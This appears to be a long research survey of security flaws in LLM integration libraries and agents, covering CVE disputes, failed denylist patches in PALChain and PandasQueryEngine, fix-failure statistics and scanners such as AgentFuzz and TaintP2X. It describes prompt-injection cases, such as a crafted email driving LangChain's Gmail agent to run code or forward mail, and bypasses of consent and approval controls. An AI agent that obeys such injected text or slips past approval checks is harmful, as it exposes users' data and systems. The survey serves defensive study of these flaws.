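Filters inside a library are also unreliable. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner for tool descriptions caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. NVIDIA regards a sandbox as the only reliable boundary for generated code. If NVIDIA is right, adding another filter to the library might mainly give deployers false confidence.

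Vulnerability reporters reply that many people will deploy a library without changing its defaults. JFrog gives the example of Vanna's charts, which were on by default. A security firm that Consumer Reports hired to assess one of its applications flagged a component that generated and ran code as a problem. The firm considered such components notoriously hard to secure.

Responsibility also can't pass to a deployer who can't act on it. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was a platform that let customers build and publish agents. It had few restrictions because the developers regarded it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before production. But the agents' code ran on the provider's servers, where customers could not have built a sandbox. The bug-fixing assistant's team argued that a user who tagged an issue for review was "consenting to any and all actions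 performed by the agent". But a stranger might have written the issue, and the user might not see all the text that the model would read.

Both sides think generated code belongs in a sandbox, but they disagree about who should set it up and what should happen if nobody does. A library can supply the sandbox itself, as the library in NVIDIA's example did, and let the deployer decide whether to turn it off. Eykholt and colleagues favour something similar, ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, because they think most developers and users lack the expertise to secure agents themselves. This approach would be somewhat less convenient for users, and it would do little for a database query, where the deployer still has to choose the account's permissions.

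### How record-keepers treated the disagreement

LlamaIndex's argument about Evaporate resembles the CVE Program's exception for well-documented defaults. In practice, similar disagreements have ended differently.

| Reported problem | Maintainers' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vanna's generated charts, 2024 | Deployers who expose the feature should use a sandbox | Two CVE records |
| LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain, 2024 | Documentation told developers to control database access | CVE record from huntr |
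| LangChain's SQL agent reading and writing files, 2024 | No reason in the public list | Closed on huntr as "informative" |
| LlamaIndex's Evaporate, 2024 | It openly uses `exec` | HiddenLayer advisory without a CVE number |
| LangChain's Gmail toolkit, 2025 | The application developer's code was at fault | CVE record marked "disputed" |
| LlamaIndex's file paths, 2026 | Boundaries are the user's responsibility, according to Ponte | Marked "not applicable", no CVE record |

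Huntr handled both of the 2024 LangChain reports, and both involved database features, but only one is known to have become a CVE record. The SQL agent report had a critical rating when it was closed. There may have been a good technical reason for the different outcomes, but the public list doesn't include one.

The clearest formal dispute concerns LangChain's Gmail toolkit, which lets a model read and send email. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection in which a crafted email could lead to code execution. It also notes LangChain's objection that the problem came from "user-written code that does not adhere to the LangChain security practices". The entry remains published with a "disputed" mark, which shows that the supplier disagrees but does not decide who is right. CISA labelled the entry as code injection. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), the official record,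 includes the same objection.

Other databases did not always include LangChain's objection. CIRCL's *GHSA-3g6x-vq45-v2jv* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, rates the flaw critical and omits the objection, even though the advisory changed after LangChain's note was in the official record. GitHub's staff had not reviewed the advisory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* describes a vulnerability in the LangChain project and offers no mitigation. In *Security Vulnerability*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user who had found the flaw in two databases asked when a new release would fix it, although LangChain saw nothing in the library to fix.

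The forum post also describes an injected email that makes the agent forward the victim's messages or send new ones. LangChain's objection covers only the code execution. An agent with permission to send email could presumably forward or send these messages without any unsafe code from the application developer, so blaming that code settles only part of the dispute.

### MITRE's note on overreliance

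MITRE suggests in its entry on unvalidated AI output that developers may overrate input filtering and model alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend). If so, many maintainers knew about the danger but overestimated how well these measures protected them.

MITRE cites no study of developers for this claim. The entry repeats it word for word for the design and implementation of a product, and its references are guidance on handling output and publications about guardrails, which are filters placed around a model. The entry's only example of a real flaw is the ChatGPT interface that checked input but not output. That fits with relying on input filters, but it is one case, and we can't tell from it what the developers assumed. MITRE acknowledges that there may not be enough detailed real-world examples to find patterns.

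In the entry, MITRE recommends giving the model's output no special privileges because it can't be trusted, but also lists guardrails and better training examples as mitigations. A developer who read only about those two might develop the overconfidence that MITRE warns about.

### Interviews and surveys

The obvious way to test MITRE's suggestion is to ask developers, but no published survey or interview study seems to have asked builders of LLM integrations whether they expected hostile output. The closest studies covered other topics.

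*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews, held between February and May 2026, with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. The interviews covered participants' backgrounds, their organisations, development processes, challenges, skills and open-ended questions. They produced 52 findings, 23 of them about challenges. Security was not a separate topic, though it could have come up under challenges.

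*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports hour-long interviews with five practitioners, whose projects included banking chatbots and a system that turns questions into SQL. The interviewers asked how teams find, diagnose and fix failures. A developer could answer those questions by discussing only incorrect output, without considering an attacker.

Security specialists who use models in their own work have said they are cautious about the output. In *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one participant wrote, "I don't fully trust LLM outputs without additional measures", and others checked the output against security standards or with separate tools. They read the output themselves and could reject a bad answer. Someone whose program acts on thousands of replies has to write such checks into the code beforehand, and may not be a security specialist.

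Eykholt and colleagues did ask builders about security, but only two teams, after testers had already broken into their products.

### What the records can distinguish

From the records, we can identify maintainers who said that the deployer should check or contain the output. We cannot reliably distinguish maintainers who never considered hostile output from those who trusted the model or the prompt without saying so, because both may leave the same unchecked call to `exec` and the same CVE description. A filter in the code is a clue that the maintainer considered hostile output, but developers also clean up model output so that it runs properly.

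Even a clear statement about the deployer's role is evidence of what the maintainer believed when the flaw was found only if it predates the report. LlamaIndex's comment predates HiddenLayer's advisory, since it was already in the code that HiddenLayer examined. Vanna's guide and LangChain's 2023 post both came after reports of flaws, when a maintainer has an obvious reason to say that safety was always somebody else's job, whether or not they had thought so before.

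Bounty discussions might reveal more about maintainers' earlier beliefs. For *SoK*, an earlier version of their study of 529 vulnerabilities, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected the comments on huntr reports, including exchanges between maintainers and the people who found the flaws. They used the comments to classify causes and fixes. Another team could search the same exchanges for what maintainers said they had expected the model to do.

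## What the patches changed and how often they held

A patch shows what a maintainer was willing to change after someone reported a flaw. Few patches completely remove the trust in model output. A filter on generated code, for example, still relies on the model never writing harmful code that the filter's author didn't foresee, and such filters often failed. Among popular agent applications, fixes for flaws in which model output controls a tool seem to have failed more than twice as often as fixes for other flaws.

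### What each kind of fix still assumes

A developer can inspect model output before acting on it and block whatever looks dangerous. LangChain, for instance, added a denylist to PALChain, a feature that solves reasoning and arithmetic problems by running model-written Python. Another option is to run the output unchanged but limit what it can affect, with a sandbox, a read-only database account or restricted network access. A developer can also replace a general interpreter with a narrower one, such as a calculator library, which can't express most of what Python can.

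Some projects instead ask a person to approve each action, or keep a risky feature off unless a developer turns it on. Others remove the feature or move it to a package marked as experimental.

| What the fix does | What the code still assumes about model output | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the output | Anything harmful in it is something the check will catch | PALChain, PandasQueryEngine, LanceDocChatAgent, ChuanhuChatGPT |
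| Limits what the output can do | Nothing it can do within the limits matters much | Vanna's advice to use a sandbox and narrow database permissions |
| Replaces the interpreter with a narrower one | Nothing the narrower tool accepts is harmful | LLMMathChain, and the two tool servers that switched to `execFile` |
| Asks a person | It is harmless whenever the person has agreed | GraphCypherQAChain's setting, the consent step in Strands Agents Tools |
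| Removes the feature | Nothing, for anyone who no longer has the code | FinanceChatLlamaPack |
| Moves the feature to an experimental package | The same as before | PandasQueryEngine, several LangChain components |

Not all of these were responses to a CVE. Strands Agents Tools, for example, already had its consent step when somebody found a way to bypass it.

The table leaves out documentation warnings because they don't change the code. The code still relies on its original assumption, and the deployer has to make it true. Moving a feature to an experimental package is only slightly stronger than a warning, since users have to choose to install the package but then run much the same code.

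### The history of PandasQueryEngine

LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table. It gives the model the user's question and the table's first few rows. The model writes an expression for pandas, the Python library for tables, and LlamaIndex evaluates it. For example, if someone asks which city has the largest population, the model writes a line of code that finds the largest population and returns that city's name.

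The default prompt gives the model five instructions, such as to print only the expression and not to put it in quotation marks. All five are about getting a usable answer, and none is about safety. Because the prompt includes rows from the table, whoever wrote the table can also influence the code.

OSV's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), published on 15 August 2023, describes arbitrary code execution through this feature in LlamaIndex 0.7.13 and earlier, with a severity score of 9.8. The databases list different fixed versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-148* (2023) gives 0.7.14, while GCVE's *GHSA-2xxc-73fv-36f7* (2023), a copy of GitHub's advisory, gives 0.9.14. If 0.9.14 is correct, a developer who relied on the PYSEC entry could have run a vulnerable version for many releases while believing it was safe.

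LlamaIndex kept the feature but, according to Wang and colleagues, patched it to reject code that contained certain patterns. LlamaIndex also restricted which names the code could use. The feature was then safe only if every harmful program contained a forbidden pattern or needed a forbidden name.

That assumption was wrong. NVD's *CVE-2024-3271 Detail* describes how attackers could get past the pattern check and run operating-system commands on the server. OSV's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024) dates the record to 16 April 2024 and links to another code change as the fix. It gives the fixed version as "10.26", presumably a typo for 0.10.26, and lists the version range as unresolved. NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* covers another failure in the same function and calls it a bypass of the 2023 fix.

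LlamaIndex then moved PandasQueryEngine to its experimental package. A few days earlier, someone who appears to be a maintainer had announced the move on LlamaIndex's community site, explaining that the feature allowed arbitrary code execution and that "the security issues on the package are a pain". LlamaIndex may therefore have moved it partly to stop the security reports.

LlamaIndex moved the filter along with the feature, but HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) reports that attackers could still run their own code in version 0.10.29 and later. By then LlamaIndex had an allowlist of nine libraries that generated code could import. Six came from outside Python's core, and HiddenLayer considered these a substantial risk because they contain functions attackers could misuse, for example to read and write files.

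HiddenLayer's finding has no CVE number because LlamaIndex exempts its experimental package. The CVE records therefore show only two failures of the filter, both in 2024, which wrongly suggests that the second patch held.

LlamaIndex's documentation was inconsistent about the risk. The reference page for version 0.9.48, LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, warned that arbitrary code execution was possible and that production use would need heavy sandboxing. But a tutorial from before the move, which survives in an unofficial copy of the documentation, said the feature had measures to "enforce safety and prevent arbitrary code execution". How safe developers thought the feature was could depend on which page they read. LlamaIndex has kept the filter but no longer presents it as sufficient. Its current guide mentions "some level of filtering" and advises against production use without heavy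 sandboxing or virtual machines.

### Why checks on generated code are fragile

Checking generated code means predicting what it will do from how it is written. Python offers many ways to write the same operation, and a denylist blocks only those its author thought of, so an attacker can bypass it by using one the author missed.

Rice's theorem implies that no check can always tell from a program's text whether the program will do something harmful. A check that never lets harmful code through must therefore also reject some harmless code. Allowlists reject any code they don't recognise, which denylists would let through.

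LangChain's experience with PALChain was much like LlamaIndex's. According to *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the first version ran the model's Python without any check, which led to CVE-2023-36258. LangChain's fix examined the structure of the code, which is more reliable than searching its text, and rejected certain imports and functions. Researchers soon found a way around it (CVE-2023-44467). LangChain extended the denylist, researchers got around that too, and LangChain added more names. The paper lists this second bypass as CVE-2023-27444, probably a misprint for CVE-2024-27444.

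Each round of patches blocked the attack shown in the latest report but left other routes open. In the last round, a LangChain developer retitled the proposed change because it would not have been honest to say that it prevented arbitrary code execution. The developer distinguished filtering out parts of a program's structure from listing the parts to allow, and considered filtering "impossible to guarantee".

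An allowlist avoids this problem only if its entries are narrow. LlamaIndex permitted whole libraries, each with many functions that LlamaIndex's developers hadn't written and probably hadn't reviewed one by one. The allowlist that Langroid added to LanceDocChatAgent in 2025 permits individual pandas operations, so a reviewer can realistically check what each one does.

Mistakes in the code that applies an allowlist can also defeat it. HiddenLayer lists such a flaw from November 2025, CVE-2025-62354, in Cursor, a commercial AI code editor. Cursor's "autorun" mode ran terminal commands that were on an allowlist, but an attacker could craft a command that also ran commands not on the list.

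Inspection is more dependable for output that a program only displays, because if a sanitiser removes too much, the reader loses only some formatting. Removing every unrecognised operation from a Python program would usually break it.

### Approval and opt-in settings

When a program asks for approval before each action, safety depends on the person understanding the request and refusing it if it is harmful. That is a reasonable expectation for a request to delete a named file, but less reasonable for a request to run forty lines of Python. The program must also prevent actions from running without approval, which Strands Agents Tools failed to do.

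An opt-in setting, such as LangChain's for GraphCypherQAChain, requires permission only once, from the developer who builds the application and never sees the individual outputs. If an application stops working after an upgrade, its developer may well turn on such a setting just to get it running again.

LangChain's first PALChain fix combined a denylist with two settings that let developers allow imports and command execution. Both settings were off by default, which is better than having them on because a developer who does nothing gets the stricter behaviour. But that behaviour still depended on the denylist, so leaving both settings off did not make the feature safe.

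Shen and colleagues doubt that most users know enough about security to configure these options well, and suspect that many will put convenience first. This judgement is plausible, but they did not survey users.

### How many flaws received a fix

Four datasets roughly show how often projects fixed their flaws. They include every kind of flaw in LLM software, and most of these flaws have nothing to do with model output. The last row covers the larger research dataset in which Ma and colleagues found only 11 flaws that needed a model. Its patch count comes from their comparison of datasets.

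| Dataset | Flaws with a fix | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first version | 300 of 529 | 57% |
| Shen and colleagues | 159 of 221 | 72% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 237 of 296 | 80% |
| LLMSCBench, as listed by Ma and colleagues | 1,152 of 1,229 | 94% |

The differences probably reflect the datasets more than how careful the projects were. Ma and colleagues date the flaws in LLMSCBench from 2008 to 2025, so many projects had years to fix them. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting in October 2024 and included many bounty reports from the preceding months. Shen and colleagues count a published warning as a fix. Shifat and colleagues have 296 entries for 295 advisories, presumably because one advisory affects packages in two ecosystems.

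None of these percentages is specific to flaws involving model output. Such flaws are a small minority in most of the datasets. They make up 28 of the 529 flaws in Wang and colleagues' first version, and Shifat and colleagues coded 12 of their 100 advisories for improper output handling. The overall rates would therefore be similar whether projects had fixed all of these flaws or none.

### How many fixes failed

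Wang and colleagues found that 24 of the 300 fixes (8%) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. Eleven of the 24 were meant to fix path traversal, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Six were meant to fix injection flaws, only one of which was categorized as unvalidated model output.

That failed fix led to four more vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 1.4 for all 24. It may be the PandasQueryEngine patch, which Wang and colleagues use as their example of a failed injection fix. If they put the four later vulnerabilities in the same category, that patch and its consequences account for five of the 28 cases.

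The 8% is probably too low an estimate of how many fixes eventually fail. Wang and colleagues could identify a recurrence only if someone had found and reported it by late 2024, and recent fixes had hardly been tested by then. They would also have missed any failure that a maintainer declined to treat as a vulnerability, as LlamaIndex did with HiddenLayer's report.

Shen and colleagues judged directly whether attackers could still exploit each flaw. They chose the 50 agent applications with the most GitHub stars from a list of 123, and searched the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and their GitHub issues. The issues can reveal flaws that developers fixed without publishing a record. The researchers found 221 vulnerabilities, and in 52 of them (24%) the application passed model output to a tool without proper filtering. That share is much higher than in the other datasets, which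 is expected because these applications are designed to let a model use tools.

Developers fixed 133 of the 221 flaws within 60 days, and the median time was 11 days. They took no action on 62, although they replied to the report in ten of those cases. Most of the ten concerned model output passed to tools.

Of the 159 attempted fixes, 104 (65%) ended the danger completely, 12 worked only if users configured the software correctly, and 43 (27%) left the flaw exploitable. Shen and colleagues describe 73% of the fixes as effective, which includes the 12 that depend on configuration.

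The failure rate is over three times the 8% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because Shen and colleagues count warnings and moves to experimental packages as attempted fixes. In 17 of the 43 failures, developers had only added a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Another 24 patches failed because their filters were incomplete and attackers could bypass them.

Filters were the most common fix. Developers used them for 93 flaws, replaced the code with a safer implementation for 34, published a warning for 25, removed the feature for 13 and moved it to an experimental package for 12. They used an isolated environment for only two. These numbers add up to more than 159 because some fixes combined several measures.

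Developers presumably replaced code where a safer version was available and used filters where there was none, so the filters were applied to harder problems. The totals therefore don't show that replacing code is always the better choice. They also include conventional flaws such as path traversal, where a filter only has to check whether a file path stays inside a folder.

### The failure rate for model output

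In 24 of the 43 failed fixes, the flaw involved model output passed to a tool. (These are not necessarily the 24 with incomplete filters.) Shen and colleagues don't report how many flaws of this type developers tried to fix, but the dataset contains only 52, so the failure rate was at least 46% (24 of 52).

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the other flaws. If developers tried to fix all 52 flaws involving tools, they made 107 attempts on the rest, and 19 of those failed, which is 18%. If they tried to fix fewer than 52, the gap is even wider:

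| Type of flaw | Failed fixes | Attempted fixes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output passed to a tool | 24 | At most 52 | At least 46% |
| All others | 19 | At least 107 | At most 18% |

This is the best available evidence that flaws involving model output are harder to fix than others, but it comes from a small number of projects. A feature whose filter failed repeatedly, such as PALChain, can account for several of the 24 failures. The dataset also includes repeated attempts at fixes by a few well-known frameworks that get a lot of attention from researchers, so the failure rate may be lower in ordinary software, or failures there may be less visible.

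### What the fixes cost users

Filters can block legitimate work while still letting attacks through. One PandasQueryEngine user wanted the model to use a pandas function that converts text to numbers, but the generated code had no access to the pandas library. The apparent maintainer replied that a recent version might have added that access. Access to pandas would make the feature more useful, but HiddenLayer also used pandas to demonstrate its attack.

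In a GitHub discussion, another user was trying to draw charts with Seaborn. The engine blocked the code with an error about forbidden operations and imports, even though Seaborn is one of the nine libraries on the allowlist that HiddenLayer examined. An automated assistant suggested adjustments.

Developers can't restrict some features much without making them useless. MetaGPT, which uses several model-driven agents to write software, has to run programs to test them. If a user asks for a tool that cleans up old files, the test has to delete files. Shen and colleagues quote a MetaGPT developer's reply to a report of code execution: "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality."

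A sandbox suits MetaGPT better than a filter does, because the program can delete files in a disposable copy of the system. But Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't easily start a new container for every session. Containers also don't suit tasks that must permanently change the real system, such as updating a database. Even for data analysis, someone must decide whether to give the container internet access, which would let the code fetch current data but also send private data out.

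A developer of Langflow, a visual tool for building LLM applications, rejected sandboxing for a component that runs Python because "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer wanted administrators to prevent clients from running code at all. But with even a flawed sandbox, an attacker would need a second vulnerability to reach the server. Restricting who can use the component would also leave it open to indirect prompt injection.

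Shen and colleagues suggest splitting general tools into narrower ones, such as separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts. Each would need fewer permissions, and the charting tool would not need network access. This would have suited Vanna, though it would take more work to build and would not help with tasks nobody had anticipated. These drawbacks are minimal for a calculator, judging by LLMMathChain's test score, which did not change after LangChain replaced the Python interpreter.

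### Whether fixes changed between 2023 and 2026

There is too little evidence to tell whether developers have learned from these failures and moved from inspecting output to limiting what it can do. Shen and colleagues don't break their results down by year, and two isolated environments in the whole dataset are too few to show a trend.

The individual cases don't follow a clear order either. LangChain replaced LLMMathChain's interpreter in 2023, before it and LlamaIndex had prolonged trouble with filters. In 2025, the maintainer of ios-simulator-mcp stopped using a shell, while Langroid chose an allowlist. MoviePilot still relied on a denylist of commands in 2026, and Langroid repaired an incomplete restriction that July.

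At least one project did change its advice to users. LlamaIndex first assured tutorial readers that its filter prevented arbitrary code execution, then later recommended a sandbox. But its reference page had already recommended one, so even this may reflect better-coordinated documentation more than a change of mind.

Shen and colleagues have published their dataset, including how long each fix took, so another team could sort the 52 flaws involving tools by date and type of fix. There are fewer than 20 of these flaws a year, so only a large change in the types of fix would be visible. Patches also omit much of what deployers do to limit the effects of model output, because a company can usually give its chatbot a read-only database account or run generated code on a separate machine without changing the library.

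## What program analysis finds in code that had no record

Vulnerability records include only flaws that somebody reported. Several research teams have instead searched source code for places where model output can reach a dangerous operation. One team found previously unknown flaws in 14 of 20 popular agents. Another searched thousands of more ordinary projects and found suspicious paths in fewer than 2% of them.

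### Taint analysis

Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program. The analyst marks where the data enters (the source) and lists the operations where it could do harm (the sinks). Software then traces the data from the source to the sinks. If a function copies a tainted value into a longer text, that text becomes tainted too. The software reports a possible flaw when tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a check that makes it safe.

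In an ordinary web application, the source is usually something a user typed. But a program like Vanna sends the user's question to a model, which returns different text. No line of the program turns the question into Python, so an analysis that follows the question may lose track of it at the model.

Analysts can mark the model's reply as a source, so they don't need to know how the model produced it. If the reply reaches `exec` unchecked, the analysis has found a trust assumption in the code. It can't always show whether the output is authoritative, though, because a deployer may have limited the damage outside the code, for example with a read-only database account.

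Marking the reply as a source also produces some irrelevant results. If the developer wrote the entire prompt in advance, an outsider cannot influence the reply, so the analyst has to work out who can put text into the prompt.

Static analysis tools read the code without running it. They are practical to use on thousands of projects, but they report many paths that could never occur in practice. Fuzzing tools run the program repeatedly with varied inputs. They produce far fewer false alarms, but somebody has to install and configure every project.

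### LLMSmith

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large search, described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, which appeared at a security conference in 2024. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code and works backwards through the functions that call them until it reaches one that an application developer would use. It doesn't trace the data, so the researchers checked the results by hand.

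The researchers examined 11 frameworks and found 20 vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 17, and the researchers were credited with 13 CVE numbers. The abstract reports flaws in all 11 frameworks, but the correct count is 10, because the detailed results list none for Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a separate container.

An attacker could trigger three of the 20 flaws, including both of those in Langflow, with a file or a direct request rather than a prompt. An attacker could reach the other 17 through a prompt, and they affected nine of the 11 frameworks.

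The paper gives two false-alarm rates, 13.7% and 2.0%, which seem to measure different things. LLMSmith reported 51 chains of function calls, and the researchers could get 44 of them to run arbitrary code. The other seven make up the 13.7%. The 2.0% is one chain, presumably the only one the tool pieced together incorrectly.

Liu, Deng and colleagues also tested 51 live applications and could exploit 17 (33%). They chose applications that used functions known to be vulnerable, or whose descriptions resembled those of applications that did. Of the 51, 13 malfunctioned and 10 could not run code at all. The 17 exploited applications were 61% of the remaining 28. Only two applications clearly kept the generated code off the server, by running it in the user's browser.

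### AgentFuzz

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that writes requests in ordinary language, tracks how close each one gets to a sink, and revises the most promising ones. They ran it on 20 open-source agents that offered a web service and had more than 1,000 GitHub stars.

AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers, although one passage of the paper gives 27. LLMSmith, run on the same agents, found ten of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms, often because the user could not influence the data that reached the sink or because the developer had added a check that LLMSmith did not recognise.

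The researchers had hoped to test AgentFuzz on known flaws to measure how many it missed, but they couldn't find enough public demonstrations of them. Instead they randomly sampled 83 places where an agent called a dangerous function and AgentFuzz had reported nothing. In 78 of these, users could not get harmful text to the function through a prompt. Strict checks protected another four, and one was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed.

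This sample allows a rough estimate of how often these developers did check, which cannot be determined from the records. The 20 agents called dangerous functions in 828 places. Assuming that each of the 34 known flaws corresponds to one of these calls, about 794 remain. If the sample is typical, those include about 38 protected calls and ten undiscovered flaws. With the known flaws, that makes about 82 places where a user's text could reach the function or the check in front of it, and a little over half of them had no adequate protection. The estimate is based on only five calls from the sample, so the true share could be very different.

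The same project can also contain both careful and careless code. Developers of the agent BiSheng restricted the input to one `eval` call so tightly that only certain numbers could get through. Yet BiSheng had seven of the 34 flaws, more than any other agent. Describing its developers as generally trusting or distrusting model output would be misleading.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that agent developers tend to put security instructions in prompts even where a check in the code would work. They give no count of such cases but offer a clear example. The prompt for TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, includes an instruction that the planner "must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks". Unlike Vanna's prompts, which mostly concerned getting usable output, this instruction was written for security. TaskWeaver's developers had evidently considered hostile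 requests and relied on the model, at least in part, to refuse them.

Such instructions and the models' own training did hinder some attacks. The researchers needed techniques to overcome them in 14 of the 34 cases and to escape restrictions on the code in five. At least 15 of the flaws required neither kind of technique.

### TaintP2X

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) presents a static analysis tool for Python that marks model output itself as the source. It lists 97 functions through which programs commonly receive a model's reply, and 236 sinks. The tool also uses a language model to recognise functions that developers have written around those 97, and to discard paths where the prompt is fixed or a check seems adequate. It therefore relies on a model to judge whether checks on model output work. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the model's decisions mostly agreed with them (a kappa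 of 0.85).

The researchers collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a call to a model and a dangerous function, and analysed the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. The analysis flagged 263 cases, which the language model reduced to 114. The researchers judged 78 of these genuine and 36 (32%) false alarms. Elsewhere they report 101 paths in 75 projects, but it is unclear how these figures relate to the others.

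The researchers reported 40 of the problems to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five when the paper came out. The paper gives no number of new CVEs. The researchers left the other problems unreported, mostly because an advisory or the documentation already covered them, the damage would be minor, or the code was only a test or demonstration. A maintainer would therefore not always consider a real path from a model to a sink to be a vulnerability.

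In both of the paper's detailed cases, the developers had tried to restrict the model. A component for ComfyUI, a visual tool for building AI workflows, filtered generated code with an incomplete denylist. gpt-engineer, which lets a model edit a codebase, had a faulty check meant to keep the edits inside one folder.

### Tool servers and third-party skills

*Exposed by Design* (2026) lists three earlier large scans of MCP tool servers, which covered 1,899 repositories, 39,884 repositories and 67,057 registry entries. The second, *VIPER-MCP* (2026), uses taint analysis to find paths from a server's tools to dangerous functions. None of these scans tested servers in use. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 of the 640 servers it had confirmed on the public internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received GitHub advisories.

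These numbers are large compared with the records that existed before. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the NVD in February 2026 and found 35 vulnerabilities in open-source tool servers. They also searched the issue pages of 100 popular servers and found 18 valid reports that were not among the 35. The NVD was therefore missing about a third of these 53 publicly reported flaws. The real gap is probably wider, because the issue-page search covered only 100 projects.

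About 81% of the 53 were taint-style flaws, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from November, has only 24 validated entries, 14 of them critical. Some flaws in tool servers don't require a model, so none of these totals measures misplaced trust in model output.

Agents that load skills have a related problem. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that teaches an agent to do a particular task. Users often install skills written by strangers. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked the content of skills as the source and tested 11 open-source agents with a tool called TrustProbe. They verified 104 vulnerabilities, of which 49 involved running commands, 27 disclosing files and 22 modifying them. Every agent had at least one vulnerability, and OpenClaw had 24.

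The 104 flaws are not directly comparable with CVE counts, because the researchers counted each path through the code separately, and one CVE record can cover several. They also ran the agents with permissive settings. Eight of the agents had approval controls that applied to 89 of the flaws, and 31 of those (35%) were still exploitable under the strictest settings the researchers could use.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues accept consent as a defence only if the user agreed to that class of action. Maintainers might argue that anyone who installs a skill has agreed to let the agent follow it. That argument has some force for commands that the skill openly needs, but much less for the 31 flaws that persisted under strict approval settings, because users with those settings had asked for restrictions that the agent did not apply properly.

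### Shares of projects and shares of records

Four of these searches allow a calculation of how many projects had at least one flaw:

| Tool | What the researchers examined | With at least one flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 10 | 91% |
| LLMSmith | 51 applications likely to be vulnerable | 17 | 33% |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with a web service | 14 | 70% |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 repositories with a model and a dangerous function | 75 | 1.6% |
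| TrustProbe | 11 agents that load skills | 11 | 100% |

The TaintP2X figure is less certain than the others because developers had confirmed only seven of the flaws. If only those seven were real, the share would be at most 0.15%.

AgentFuzz's 70% is arguably too low, since it counts only new flaws. Four of the six agents with no new flaw (Vanna, PandasAI, ChuanhuChatGPT and Quivr) already had at least one CVE record for a flaw involving model output. Counting older versions, 18 of the 20 agents had been vulnerable in this way.

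The gap between 1.6% and 70% probably comes more from the choice of projects than from the tools. Agents are built to act on model output, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose agents that strangers could reach over the web. A repository in the TaintP2X study only had to contain a model call and a dangerous function, and in most of them the analysis found no connection between the two. The method also matters, because TaintP2X found only 27 of 35 known flaws (77%) in a test. It may do worse on unfamiliar software, since 22 of the 35 flaws were code injection and 14 were in LangChain.

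In the coded samples, about 1% to 12% of records described flaws that clearly involved model output. The 1.6% is a share of projects, not records, so it falls within that range only by coincidence.

The 89 popular applications that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied are a fairer comparison. Ten of them (11%) had a published advisory of any kind, whereas AgentFuzz found new flaws in 70% of the agents it tested. A lack of advisories is therefore weak evidence that an application's code is safe. However, the two groups of software differ, and the agents may have been riskier to begin with.

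None of these figures is a rate for all LLM integrations. The searches covered mainly popular open-source projects, mostly in Python, although some of the 51 applications in the LLMSmith study had no public code. Several teams also chose software that was likely to be vulnerable. Tools that companies build for their own use are missing from both the program analyses and the vulnerability records, and the records also depend on which software people chose to examine.

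The high shares may also reflect a lack of testing as much as trust in models. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a similar search for a different problem, requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. The search found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents. Apparently, almost any systematic search of this software found flaws.

### How far the records undercount, and how scans change them

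The number of records can't be multiplied by a single factor to estimate the number of flaws, but two studies give a rough sense of the gap. AgentFuzz found 34 unknown flaws in 20 agents, while Ma and colleagues found only 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in all the records for 230 components. Records remain incomplete even after a scan. Two of the 14 agents in which AgentFuzz found flaws received no CVE number from the study. In LLMSmith's results, three of the 20 flaws had no CVE number, and one number covered three separate LangChain functions.

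The scans also miss flaws. LLMSmith looked for only three code-running functions, which explains 16 of the 25 flaws it missed in the comparison with AgentFuzz. TaintP2X has a much longer list, but its five categories of sink do not include displaying text in a browser, so it would not report a chat window that runs scripts from a model's reply.

These choices affect the records, because researchers report what they find. LLMSmith and AgentFuzz together led to 36 CVE numbers, which is a lot for a type of flaw with so few records. These CVEs include the first record for LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine and the second for Vanna's charts. Code execution makes up nearly half of the hand-coded cases, perhaps partly because early scanners looked for little else.

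Existing records also influence scanners. He and colleagues took 17 of their 35 test cases from the LLMSmith and AgentFuzz papers, and found the other 18 by searching bounty reports and vulnerability databases. A tool that does well on this test is good at finding flaws like those already on record, and its discoveries then add more of the same kind. So when scans and records show the same flaws to be common, the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

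Scans can also distort trends. The 68 advisories from *Exposed by Design* are nearly twice the 35 tool-server vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues had found in the NVD a few months earlier. All 68 came from one team testing a few hundred servers, but someone who plotted advisories by month might conclude that developers had suddenly become more careless.

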